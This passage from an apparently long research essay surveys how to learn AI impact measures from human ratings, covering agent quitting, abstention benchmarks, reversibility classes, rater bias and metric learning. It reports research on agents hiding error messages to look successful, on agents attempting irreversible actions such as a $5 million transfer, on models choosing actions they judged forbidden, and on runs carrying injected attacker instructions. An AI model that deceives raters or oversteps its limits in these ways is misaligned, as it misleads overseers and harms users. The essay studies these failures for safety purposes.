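where each a is an action and each ω is the observation that followed it. They use ToolEmu, a 2023 test environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so an agent can empty a bank account without anyone losing money. ToolEmu gives every log two scores, each from 0 to 3. One is for safety and the other is for helpfulness, and both depend on the log and the user's instruction.

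An impact score would compare the log with one from the same simulation in which the agent did nothing, and it wouldn't require the instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access to a smart lock. The request is ambiguous, so the agent could let in the wrong Alice. Whether granting access is safe depends on who the user meant. The impact is much the same whichever Alice gets in, because either way someone can now open a door that they otherwise couldn't.

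ToolEmu could easily produce both logs, and one group of people could rate the difference between them while another rated how well the agent had served the user. This would test the original question on real pairs of histories. However, raters who read only the logs would miss any effect that no tool reported.

Bonagiri and colleagues used the two scores to test what happens when agents are allowed to quit. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks with vague but well-meant instructions. In one condition, the agent had to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences. Average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Results for three of the models show that these changes varied widely between models.

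| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |

Surprisingly, an agent can abandon 72% of its tasks and remain almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, and helpfulness was already only about 1 out of 3. The tradeoff looks less favourable for the six proprietary models, which gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. Telling agents that they could quit, without saying when they should, raised safety by only 0.17 on average.

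The language model Qwen3-32B, rather than a person, gave these logs both scores, and it was also one of the models under test. The results are therefore evidence about what one model rates as safe, and the size of the gain could change with human raters.

### Knowing when not to act

Quitting keeps impact low only if the agent quits in time. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that a user asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled the flight first, then found that the booking was impossible and told the user so. If such an agent then does nothing more, the user has no flight. Under a baseline that starts from the current moment, this outcome counts as normal, much as the broken vase did once the door was open.

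Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. It should refuse or ask in the other, which differs in one detail, such as a missing name or two records that contradict each other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and random guessing gets at most 25% right. Three people checked a sample of the pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed.

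The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and in 59.1% of those where they should have held back. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier. Later models may do better, but progress has been uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

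An agent with any sense of impact should hold back more reliably when an action can't be undone. But the models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and 61.8% of those that would only produce a report. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent, so lack of information was often not the cause.

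### Whether an action can be undone

A designer could supply the missing caution by labelling each tool by whether its effects are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. An action belongs in R1 if the person responsible can restore the earlier state exactly. The person must have a full record of that state and the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small difference that the person has agreed to accept.

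They keep reversibility separate from severity, so it also differs from harm. Publishing a notice with a typo is irreversible but trivial, while deleting a hospital's records for an hour may be fully reversible and still hurt patients. Reversibility is closer to impact but doesn't fully capture it, since migrating ten years of files could be both a huge change and easy to reverse.

Here too, the measured impact depends on the choice of baseline. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, somebody else then added to it, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy. This brought back the original file exactly but erased the other person's work. The restored file shows no impact when compared with the initial state, but the lost work counts as damage when compared with what would have happened without the agent. A procedure that merged the versions kept both when the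 edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with help from an AI system and placed 115 of them in R4. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the original class, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. About a fifth would have matched by chance. Waghmare and Sufi rightly do not treat this as an agreement rate, because there was no second independent rater. But some of the differences came from questions that someone rating impact would also face, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who can reverse it.

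They also replayed recorded agent runs, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and counted how often different rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person for approval.

| When the rule asks for approval | Attacks caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions of high severity | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that writes or changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
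| By reversibility class, taking into account what the agent has already read | 29 | 1,904 |

The severity rule needed far fewer approvals but missed most of the attacks. The reversibility rule caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule about writing, but only because it treated web page visits as a way for private data to leak. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading, it caught 18, the same number as the simple rule. An agent using the reversibility rule would interrupt its user about 1.5 times per ordinary run, which is a real drawback of erring on the side of caution.

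### Training an impact classifier last

Naiff and Goel suggest learning impact late in training. The system would first learn a world model, which lets it connect actions with their results. People would then rate the impact of those results, and a separate classifier would learn from their ratings while the world model stayed fixed. Naiff and Goel compare this with a classifier that other researchers trained to recognise injuries in text.

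This order addresses their worry that the agent's concept of low impact may drift, since a fixed world model can't distort what the classifier has learned. Human ratings would also give the system a rough but usable concept of impact in its own surroundings before anyone settles on a definition. But a deployed agent often has to keep learning, and each time its world model changes, somebody would have to check the classifier against human judgments again. Naiff and Goel also warn that the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

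The cost model in Safe RLHF comes close to this design. It is separate from the chatbot, and it starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about the world and is then trained on human labels. To turn it into an impact classifier, a researcher would mainly have to show raters two histories instead of one answer, and ask how much changed instead of whether the answer was harmful.

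One reason to keep the classifier outside the agent is that a model may judge an action to be forbidden and still prefer it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open-weight models scenarios in which one action was possible but broke a stated policy. They asked each model to judge the action as ALLOW or BLOCK, and separately to choose its next action from a list. In 60 test scenarios, Qwen answered BLOCK but still preferred the action 16 times, Mistral 35 times, and Gemma all 60 times.

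The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal state during the judgement could also tell safe from unsafe actions using the internal state during the choice, with a score of 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues then altered the internal state. A change that strongly pushed the judgement towards BLOCK affected the choice of action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally large change aimed at the choice itself.

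So an agent can represent an action as forbidden and still choose it. Similarly, an agent with a perfect internal estimate of d could still choose a high-impact action. But when the researchers put a BLOCK verdict into the prompt as text, all three models' preferences shifted strongly. Developers could put a separate classifier's verdict into the prompt in the same way, or use ordinary software to block the action. These experiments measured which action a model preferred in short, artificial scenarios, so they don't show how often models cause damage in practice by choosing actions they represent as forbidden.

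### What pretrained models already know about severity

If a language model's ratings of how serious an outcome is already match people's, the classifier may need few human ratings. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) defines a severity scale that such a classifier could use. Minor harm affects individuals for a short time, and they recover without help. Moderate harm requires the government or professionals to step in, and severe harm requires national or international resources. The levels depend on how many people are affected and how hard recovery is, which a measure of impact would naturally include too. But the scale covers only harmful events, so it can't be used to rate large, welcome changes.

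*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how well a language model's ratings match people's. Four computer science students and the model scored the same answers to questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, rating helpfulness from 1 to 4 and severity of harm from 0 to 3. For comparison, the researchers measured how far each student's score was from the average of the other three. The model's typical error on severity was comparable to a single student's. The researchers also considered its helpfulness ratings reliable, though they tended to be lower than the students'.

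The older BeaverTails experiments support the same conclusion. GPT-4, given only written instructions, agreed with human safety judgements more often than a smaller model that Ji and colleagues had trained to judge safety. Agreement was lower for chatbots that produced more unsafe answers, where a harm measure is most needed.

This could save a lot of human effort, but it would do so for both impact and reward labels, so it doesn't clearly favour impact. A model that can grade severity can also grade helpfulness, and if its scores are consistently too low, designers could correct them with a modest number of human ratings. Four students from one department are also a narrow standard, and matching their average is little evidence that a model can rate rare catastrophic outcomes, which are the ones an impact measure most needs to get right.

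## Biased and partly informed judges

A classifier that matches people's severity ratings also reproduces their mistakes. Random mistakes average out with more labels. But if most raters are biased in the same direction, more labels only make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, so the designer has to work out what the raters would have said without the bias.

### Separating what people want from how they err

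Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observed behaviour can never settle this by itself. They describe a person by a reward function R, which holds what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The learner gets the best data imaginable, because it already knows the person's whole policy π. It looks for a planner and a reward function with

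p(R) = π

For every reward function, a planner that ignores its input and always returns π satisfies this equation, so behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. The table shows four pairs of planner and reward function that fit a person who always walks round the vase.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot with this reward function does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | −1 per second, −10 for a broken vase | Goes round the vase |
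| Picks the worst route | +1 per second, +10 for a broken vase | Breaks the vase |
| Ignores the reward and goes round | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Picks the action that pays most right now | 1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Copies the person |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program for any pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in the last two rows of the table come within a few lines of that minimum, because a programmer can build them directly from the policy. The pair in the second row is about as simple as the pair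 in the first, because reversing both parts takes only two minus signs.

A realistic description of a person is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic descriptions are longer is a conjecture, and the argument's proofs assume a reasonable programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong show in an appendix that preferring simple descriptions still fails when the measure of simplicity counts a program's running time as well as its length.

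Physicists could also reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel, but preferring simple theories still works for them because they can combine a suspect law with new starting conditions and see whether the prediction fails. Mindermann and Armstrong's learner is already given what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation of the person can help. Another difference from physics is that the reversed planner and reward function predict the person perfectly together, and become dangerous only when a robot maximises the reward function without the planner.

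Unknown beliefs cause the same difficulty as biases. In another of Mindermann and Armstrong's examples, Alice plays poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want his money and believe his hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe he has the tens.

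People still guess each other's wishes fairly well, and their guesses often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a learner needs some of these normative assumptions too. A later forum post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues more simply that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the missing information has to come from another source. If an AI already understands human concepts, a short reference to them might be enough to supply it.

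### The same gap in judgements of impact

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem doesn't mention impact, so what follows is an inference from it, not a published result. Raters' answers depend on a true measure d and on a reporting rule that turns d into ratings. The rule corresponds to the planner in the theorem, and any measure can fit any set of ratings under some rule. Impact appears to have one advantage over reward because it can't be negative. Reversing the sign of d gives negative numbers, so the designer can reject that solution immediately.

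Other bad solutions also pass this test. Suppose raters give a scratched floor 1, a broken vase 2 and a fire 10. Each of the last four columns shows a possible true measure under a different assumption about the raters.

| What happened | Rating | If raters are accurate | If raters compress large impacts | If raters reverse the order | If raters ignore impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
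| Scratched floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken vase | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fire | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |

All four measures are non-negative and give zero for no change. Under the third, the robot would choose burning down the office over scratching the floor. To exclude the last two measures, the designer has to assume that ratings depend only on impact and that a larger impact always gets a higher rating. This assumption fixes the order of the outcomes but leaves the size and shape of the measure open, because the first two measures both satisfy it.

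Reward learners already make a similar assumption, that people more often choose what they prefer, so non-negativity gives impact only a small advantage. A more useful difference is that people can count some changes, while there is no similar independent count of how good an outcome is. A designer can show raters one broken vase and then ten, and see how much the ratings rise. The count doesn't determine how much the tenth vase matters, but if the ratings hardly rise, the raters may be misjudging impact.

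### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In a well-known survey, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues made this kind of check with money instead of ratings (*Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, 2010, a reprint of a 1992 monograph). They asked people at two shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent migrating waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds. They gave each person only one figure for the number of birds.

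| Birds saved | Respondents | Mean payment | Standard deviation | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $187 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $132 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $166 | $25 |

The mean payment rose by only 10% when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Tests that compared the three sets of answers directly found no significant differences. One of the researchers' two statistical models suggested a higher payment for 200,000 birds, but the difference was only marginally significant and the other model fitted the data better. The essay *Scope Insensitivity*, named after this weak response to the size of a problem, gives the same three means. It also describes a survey in which people in four western US states valued protecting 57 wilderness areas only 28% more than protecting one.

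A designer who treated these payments as ratings of impact and fitted a straight line to the means would get

penalty = 78.56 + 0.0000465 × (number of birds killed)

The agent's penalty is about $79 for the first bird it kills and rises by $1 for every 21,500 more. If the survey means are used directly as penalties, a plan that is certain to kill 2,000 birds has a penalty of $80. A plan with a one in 20 chance of killing 200,000 has an expected penalty of $4.40, so the agent would choose it even though it kills five times as many birds on average.

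The data also don't determine the shape of the penalty. A curve that rises 1.4% with each doubling of deaths fits the three means about as well as the line does. For two million birds, the line gives a penalty of $172 and the curve gives $90.

These results may not hold for other surveys. Exxon paid for this one while preparing for litigation over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of this kind of research, identifies over 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, so a designer has reason not to rely on this survey alone. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) analysed payments to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its baseline analysis was ambiguous about whether payments rose with the size of the spill.

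A payment is also not a rating of impact, because it depends on income and because some people may have been expressing support for wildlife in general instead of paying for a particular number of birds. People might judge impact better if they were asked how much had changed. Anyone who saw the two numbers side by side would surely say that 200,000 deaths is the larger change, but such unanimous answers would again reveal little beyond which change is larger.

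### Moral approval and inaction

Raters' opinion of a change may also affect their judgement of it. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. Of these people, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories, so whether the side effect was good or bad changed how people described his action.

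Knobe asked about intention, not the size of the change, so his result is only indirect evidence about impact ratings. The risk of bias is greatest if designers ask raters which changes were side effects, because deciding whether a change was part of the task is close to deciding whether somebody intended it. Asking how much changed might avoid the problem. To test this, researchers could have the robot rearrange the desks in two offices in the same way, tell raters that the staff in one office like the result and the staff in the other hate it, and compare the impact ratings.

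If people do give lower impact ratings to actions they approve of, the errors would occur in the cases where Naiff and Goel most want caution, such as their example of restraining a possible criminal. Raters who approve of the restraint might rate its impact as low, and the agent would learn that it can go ahead.

People also tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could kill some. Many said they would not vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was less likely to kill than the disease.

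This bias probably does less damage to impact labels than to reward labels. An impact measure with an inaction baseline already treats acts and omissions differently, since a robot that does nothing has zero impact whatever happens next. A designer who wants a reward function to score outcomes alone would have to correct for the bias. But the bias can still distort impact labels when the robot fails to prevent harm that its own earlier action made possible. If the robot opens the front door, drives on and lets the wind break the vase, raters need to see it open the door, because those who see only the second half of the clip may blame the wind.

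### Changes the raters can't see

Even unbiased raters can judge only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* models this by giving the rater a belief B, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could lie behind the footage. The rater scores the footage by its average value under that belief. For impact relative to a fixed baseline, this becomes

rating(footage) = Σ B(h | footage) · d(h)

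where the sum runs over the possible histories h. If the footage looks clean and raters never suspect a hidden change, they give it a rating of zero.

Suppose the camera covers the slow route but not the fast one, where the vase stands. Raters who see no damage on the fast route suspect a hidden breakage with probability q. With β = 10 and an impact of 1 for a broken vase, the fast route scores −10 − 10q and the slow one −14, so the robot takes the fast route and breaks the vase unless q is above 0.4. If the camera covers neither route and the footage looks the same for both, the two routes get the same penalty, so the robot takes the fast route however large β is and however suspicious the raters are.

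In the paper's example, a simulated assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. If the simulated user thought a hidden failure was unlikely enough, the assistant learned to hide errors. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, because the assistant's work looks better than it is.

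A judge's suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message. A user who doubted that silence meant success trained the assistant to print long logs, which the user disliked. This is overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to make a better impression. A robot with an impact penalty might similarly waste time filming every vase to show that it is unbroken.

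The paper proves that when the policy that looks best to the raters isn't truly best, and the truly best policy looks worse to them, the policy they favour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same footage.

### Modelling what raters believe

Accounting for what raters believe can undo some of this damage. The paper compared the standard method with a belief-aware one in four versions of the software examples, using a simulated user whose exact beliefs were given to the belief-aware method. The standard method never found the best policy, while the belief-aware method found it in three of the four versions. One of those three successes was luck, because the feedback didn't determine which policy was best.

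When outcomes always look the same to raters, feedback reveals only their average value under the raters' beliefs. If raters think a vase behind the camera is equally likely to be intact or broken, a rating of 0.5 fits many pairs of rewards. An impact measure has an advantage in this case, although nobody appears to have tested it. An intact vase that matches the baseline has zero impact, so an impact rating of 0.5 implies that a broken one has an impact of 1. But if the same footage could hide either a broken vase or a broken window, the two impacts can't be recovered separately, because the rating gives only their weighted sum.

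If the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But nobody can write down a rater's probability for every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a short list of features that the rater believes are present. In one example, the evaluator misses a security flaw in computer code. The table adapts this example to the office, where the rating is the sum of the impacts of the changes that raters noticed.

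| Clip | What the robot did | What raters noticed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved a chair | The chair | 1 |
| 2 | Moved a chair and broke a vase | The chair | 1 |
| 3 | Moved a chair and broke a vase | Both | 6 |

A learner that assumes raters see everything infers from the first two clips that breaking a vase has no impact. The third clip gives it a conflicting rating for the same events, and its least-squares estimate of the vase's impact becomes 2.5. A learner that is told what raters noticed infers nothing about the vase from the first two clips. From the third, it correctly infers an impact of 5, and it can then calculate that clip 2 should have been rated 6.

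Raters therefore don't have to notice every broken vase, as long as they clearly see one break and the learner knows which breakages they saw. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the true values if the features of every possible history are weighted sums of the features that raters believed were present in the examples. Without an example like clip 3, feedback on the code is even consistent with a reward for security flaws. A non-negative impact measure couldn't reward broken vases, but it could still ignore them.

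This work is theoretical, and it shifts much of the difficulty to finding out what raters noticed. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to estimate this. They show that the estimated model doesn't have to match the raters' beliefs exactly if it is flexible enough to represent them. For impact, it may be easier to inspect some of the rooms afterwards, since broken vases leave pieces. *When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions a similar compromise, which combines a few labour-intensive judgements based on everything that happened with many quick ones based on partial views.

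### Correcting the bias

Even when a designer knows the form of a bias, reversing it can greatly magnify errors in the data. In the bird survey, payments rose roughly as the number of birds to the power 0.02, so recovering the number of birds means raising the payment to a power of nearly 50. The $80 mean has a standard error of about $11, and an error of that size would change the inferred number of birds by a factor of about 500.

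A small mistake in the bias model also matters. If the designer assumes a power of 0.03 instead of 0.02, a 10% higher payment implies 24 times as many birds instead of 117 times as many. Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Bias correction may therefore work well when judgements, unlike the bird payments, respond clearly to what they are meant to measure.

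A learner can instead try to infer the bias from data. Mindermann and Armstrong describe one promising attempt, in which a flexible model of the planner starts nearly rational and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. The method still needs outside assumptions, for example that people are close to rational or that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks.

Cases where the true answer is known are easier to produce for impact than for reward. A designer could have raters judge clips with known numbers of broken vases or deleted files, fit the reporting rule to their answers, and apply it to other clips. This works only if raters follow the same rule for everything else, and the chocolate and wine results are a reason to doubt that.

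Researchers have also tried changing how people answer so that their answers fit the learner's model. They showed people the quantities that the model assumes they use, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. Each approach had a significant effect for at least one model of preferences. To measure impact, a designer could show raters the number of birds beside a scale with marked examples, and ask them to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stayed in its dock. But if raters only copy a number from a formula, the learner gets no information beyond what the formula already gives.

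### Limited attention

Rewording a question won't help if raters don't look closely enough to answer it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people can split evenly between two options for different reasons. The options may be almost equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference. Xing instead writes the log odds of a choice as

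log odds = b + k · Δ

where Δ is the true difference, k is how much attention the rater pays to it, and b is a habit such as favouring the first option. Labels reveal only the total, so they can't separate a small difference from a large one that raters hardly noticed. More labels don't solve this. Even when the designer knows k, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which option is better.

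Xing gives an example in which a majority of raters ranks each pair correctly but the learned ranking is still wrong. To apply it to impact, suppose a leaked password has a true impact of 2, a broken vase 1 and a scratched floor 0. The leak is hard to notice, so only 52.5% of raters correctly place it above the vase, and the same share place it above the scratch. The difference between the vase and the scratch is easier to see, so 62% rank those two correctly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives the scratch 0, the leak about 0.27 and the vase about 0.33. This ranks the vase above the leak, so an agent using this measure would leak the password to keep the vase from breaking.

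To look for signs of this in real data, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on pairs of answers from 32 language models. If each model had a single quality score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with 2.5% expected from noise (p = .008). This rules out a single score per model for these votes, but the misfit was small, and pooling different people and questions could also have caused it.

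Response times may provide information that labels don't. Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This supports Bobu and colleagues' suggestion about response times, but both bars were fully visible, so the data can't show how long people take when they overlook something important.

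Designers could raise raters' attention by having software list every file or object that differs between what happened and the baseline. The list, shown before raters answer, would put the leaked password next to the broken vase. This should be easier for impact than for reward, because a program can compare two records without knowing which differences are good. But the list would still leave out anything the sensors and logs did not record.

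## Conflicting judgements and how to combine them

Raters who see every difference between two records can still disagree about how much those differences matter. Naiff and Goel expect such disagreements to cause less trouble for impact than for value. They think people may agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both call the invasion of Poland impactful, but would disagree about its utility. Where people do disagree about impact, a designer can be cautious and use the highest impact that anyone assigns. For two people with measures d_A and d_B, the combined measure is

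d_A,B = max(d_A, d_B)

Naiff and Goel offer no data for either idea. As a rough model of when to expect agreement, suppose a person's rating of impact is the size of the change in value for them, whether good or bad.

| Event | Change in value for A | Change in value for B | Impact for A | Impact for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invasion that A wants and B dreads | +10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| The loss of A's old notebooks | −8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

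Ignoring whether an effect is good or bad removes the disagreement about the invasion, because people who want opposite outcomes can still agree on how large the impact is. The disagreement about the notebooks remains, because people who care about different things may not agree on its size.

### One metric and many ideals

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study a model that makes the claim of greater agreement precise, although they had recommendation systems in mind. Each item, such as a film or a colour, is a list x of n features. Everyone measures the distance between two items in the same way:

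‖x − y‖_M = √( (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y) )

The metric M is a symmetric n-by-n matrix that sets how much each feature counts and how features interact. Each person has an ideal point, the combination of features they would like best, and prefers whichever item is closer to it.

Suppose the only feature is how open an office layout is, from 0 to 10, and M is 1. Ana's ideal is 2 and Ben's is 8, so Ana prefers a layout at 3 to one at 7, and Ben prefers the reverse. Both put the two layouts 4 apart, so if the baseline is 3 and a robot rearranges the desks into a layout at 7, they agree that its impact is 4. In this model, an impact measure needs only M and the baseline, and people differ only in their ideals.

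Sharing a metric reduces the data needed from each person. With n features, the metric is a symmetric table with n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, and each ideal point has n. For 10 features, that is 55 unknowns for the metric and 10 for each ideal point, so one person alone would have to supply at least 65 measurements. A hundred people who share the metric have 55 + 1,000 = 1,055 unknowns, or about 10.6 measurements each.

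| Features | Unknowns in the metric | Unknowns in each ideal point | Measurements from one person alone | Measurements from each of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 65 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 100 | 5,150 | 150.5 |

With 10 features, learning the metric is most of the work for one person but only about 5% of it for a hundred people, where the rest is learning what each person wants. This supports Naiff and Goel's hope that learning impact is the smaller problem, but only for a group that shares a metric.

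A measurement here is the exact difference between two squared distances, as if people could say precisely how much more they liked one item than another. Canal and colleagues prove that the minimum counts are enough if the designer chooses the pairs well and, for 10 features, has at least 66 items to compare. Real answers are noisy and show only which item someone prefers. The paper's error bound implies that the number of these answers needed per person grows roughly in proportion to n + n²/K, where K is the number of people. Sharing the metric therefore still reduces how many answers each person must give, although the number will be larger than the minimum count.

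*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that asking a huge crowd a few questions each is generally not enough to learn the metric, even for a designer who wants nothing else. If each person gives n or fewer measurements, where n is the number of features, the answers provide no information about the metric M, even with infinitely many people. With 10 features, a million people who give 10 measurements each reveal nothing about M, while 55 people who give 11 each can determine it completely.

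The layout example shows why. Suppose Ana prefers layout 2 to layout 0 by 4 units of squared distance. This fits M = 1 with an ideal of 2, M = 4 with an ideal of 1.25, and any other positive M with some other ideal. Asking Ben the same question doesn't help, because his ideal is also unknown. Asking Ana to compare layouts 0 and 4 does help, because she is indifferent if M is 1 and prefers layout 0 by 24 units if M is 4.

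Wang and colleagues also describe an exception, which applies when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. People can then answer a few questions within one group, and the designer can assemble the full metric from the parts. Wang and colleagues tested this method on synthetic data.

Their negative result applies to questions about preference. If raters see the baseline and judge which of two outcomes departs further from it, the designer already knows the reference point and doesn't need to find any ideal points. By the same count, 10 features take 55 exact measurements in total, however the designer divides them among the raters. Within this model, asking directly about impact therefore requires far fewer measurements than learning what everybody wants.

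### What happens if people don't share a metric

Canal and colleagues tested their model on the colour preferences of 48 people, who had each compared all pairs of 37 colours in both orders, giving 1,332 answers per person. The three features of each colour were its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The researchers trained on up to 300 answers per person and predicted the remaining 1,032.

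A shared metric predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person when there were fewer than 20 answers per person, but separate metrics predicted better when there were many more. If everyone had used exactly the same metric, separate ones should at best have predicted as well as the shared one, so people probably weighted the features somewhat differently. The extra flexibility of separate metrics may also have compensated for other faults in the model.

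The researchers also tried the standard distance for this colour space, which was designed to match how different two colours look to people. It predicted preferences markedly worse than the learned metric, which gave most weight to lightness. The metric behind people's preferences can therefore differ from their sense of how different two things look. If a designer infers M from preferences, it may measure what matters to people's choices but differ quite a lot from how large the raters would say a change is.

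If people judge impact differently, a single metric fitted to everyone's judgements underrates impact for those who care most. Suppose deleting some old files has an impact of 0.9 for the one person in ten whose work is in them and 0.1 for everyone else. The average is 0.18, so a limit of 0.5 permits the deletion.

Fitting a separate metric for each person avoids this error but requires more measurements than fitting a shared one. With 10 features, 100 people would have to give 65 measurements each, or 6,500 in total. A compromise is to fit one metric per group, provided the designer knows who belongs in each group. Five groups of 20 people have 5 × 55 + 1,000 = 1,275 unknowns, which requires an average of 12.75 measurements per person.

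### Group differences in judged severity

Nobody appears to have compared how much groups differ about impact with how much they differ about value. The closest recent evidence is about harm. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people, balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. Each person scored about 50 images for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores an image higher than a rater from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

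| Groups compared | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. Overall reliability was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, so much of the disagreement must have been between people in the same broad group. Some narrower groups were more cohesive; for example, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

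The gaps between groups narrowed when raters judged harm to others. This fits Naiff and Goel's expectation that people agree more when a question depends less on their own values. But the raters may also have relied on similar guesses about what most people think, in which case they could agree and still be wrong.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. A designer therefore can't predict an individual's rating well from demographic labels. But adapting AI safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions, so the remaining disagreement wasn't all random error.

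Disagreement was highest for prompts of medium to high harm. This is a problem for an impact limit, which has to fall between trivial changes and obvious catastrophes. Both teams deliberately chose contested material, so people probably agree more about ordinary cases than they did in these studies. The chatbot raters discussed earlier agreed no more when ranking answers by harm than by helpfulness, so it is plausible but unproven that people agree more about impact than about reward.

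### The highest rating anyone gives

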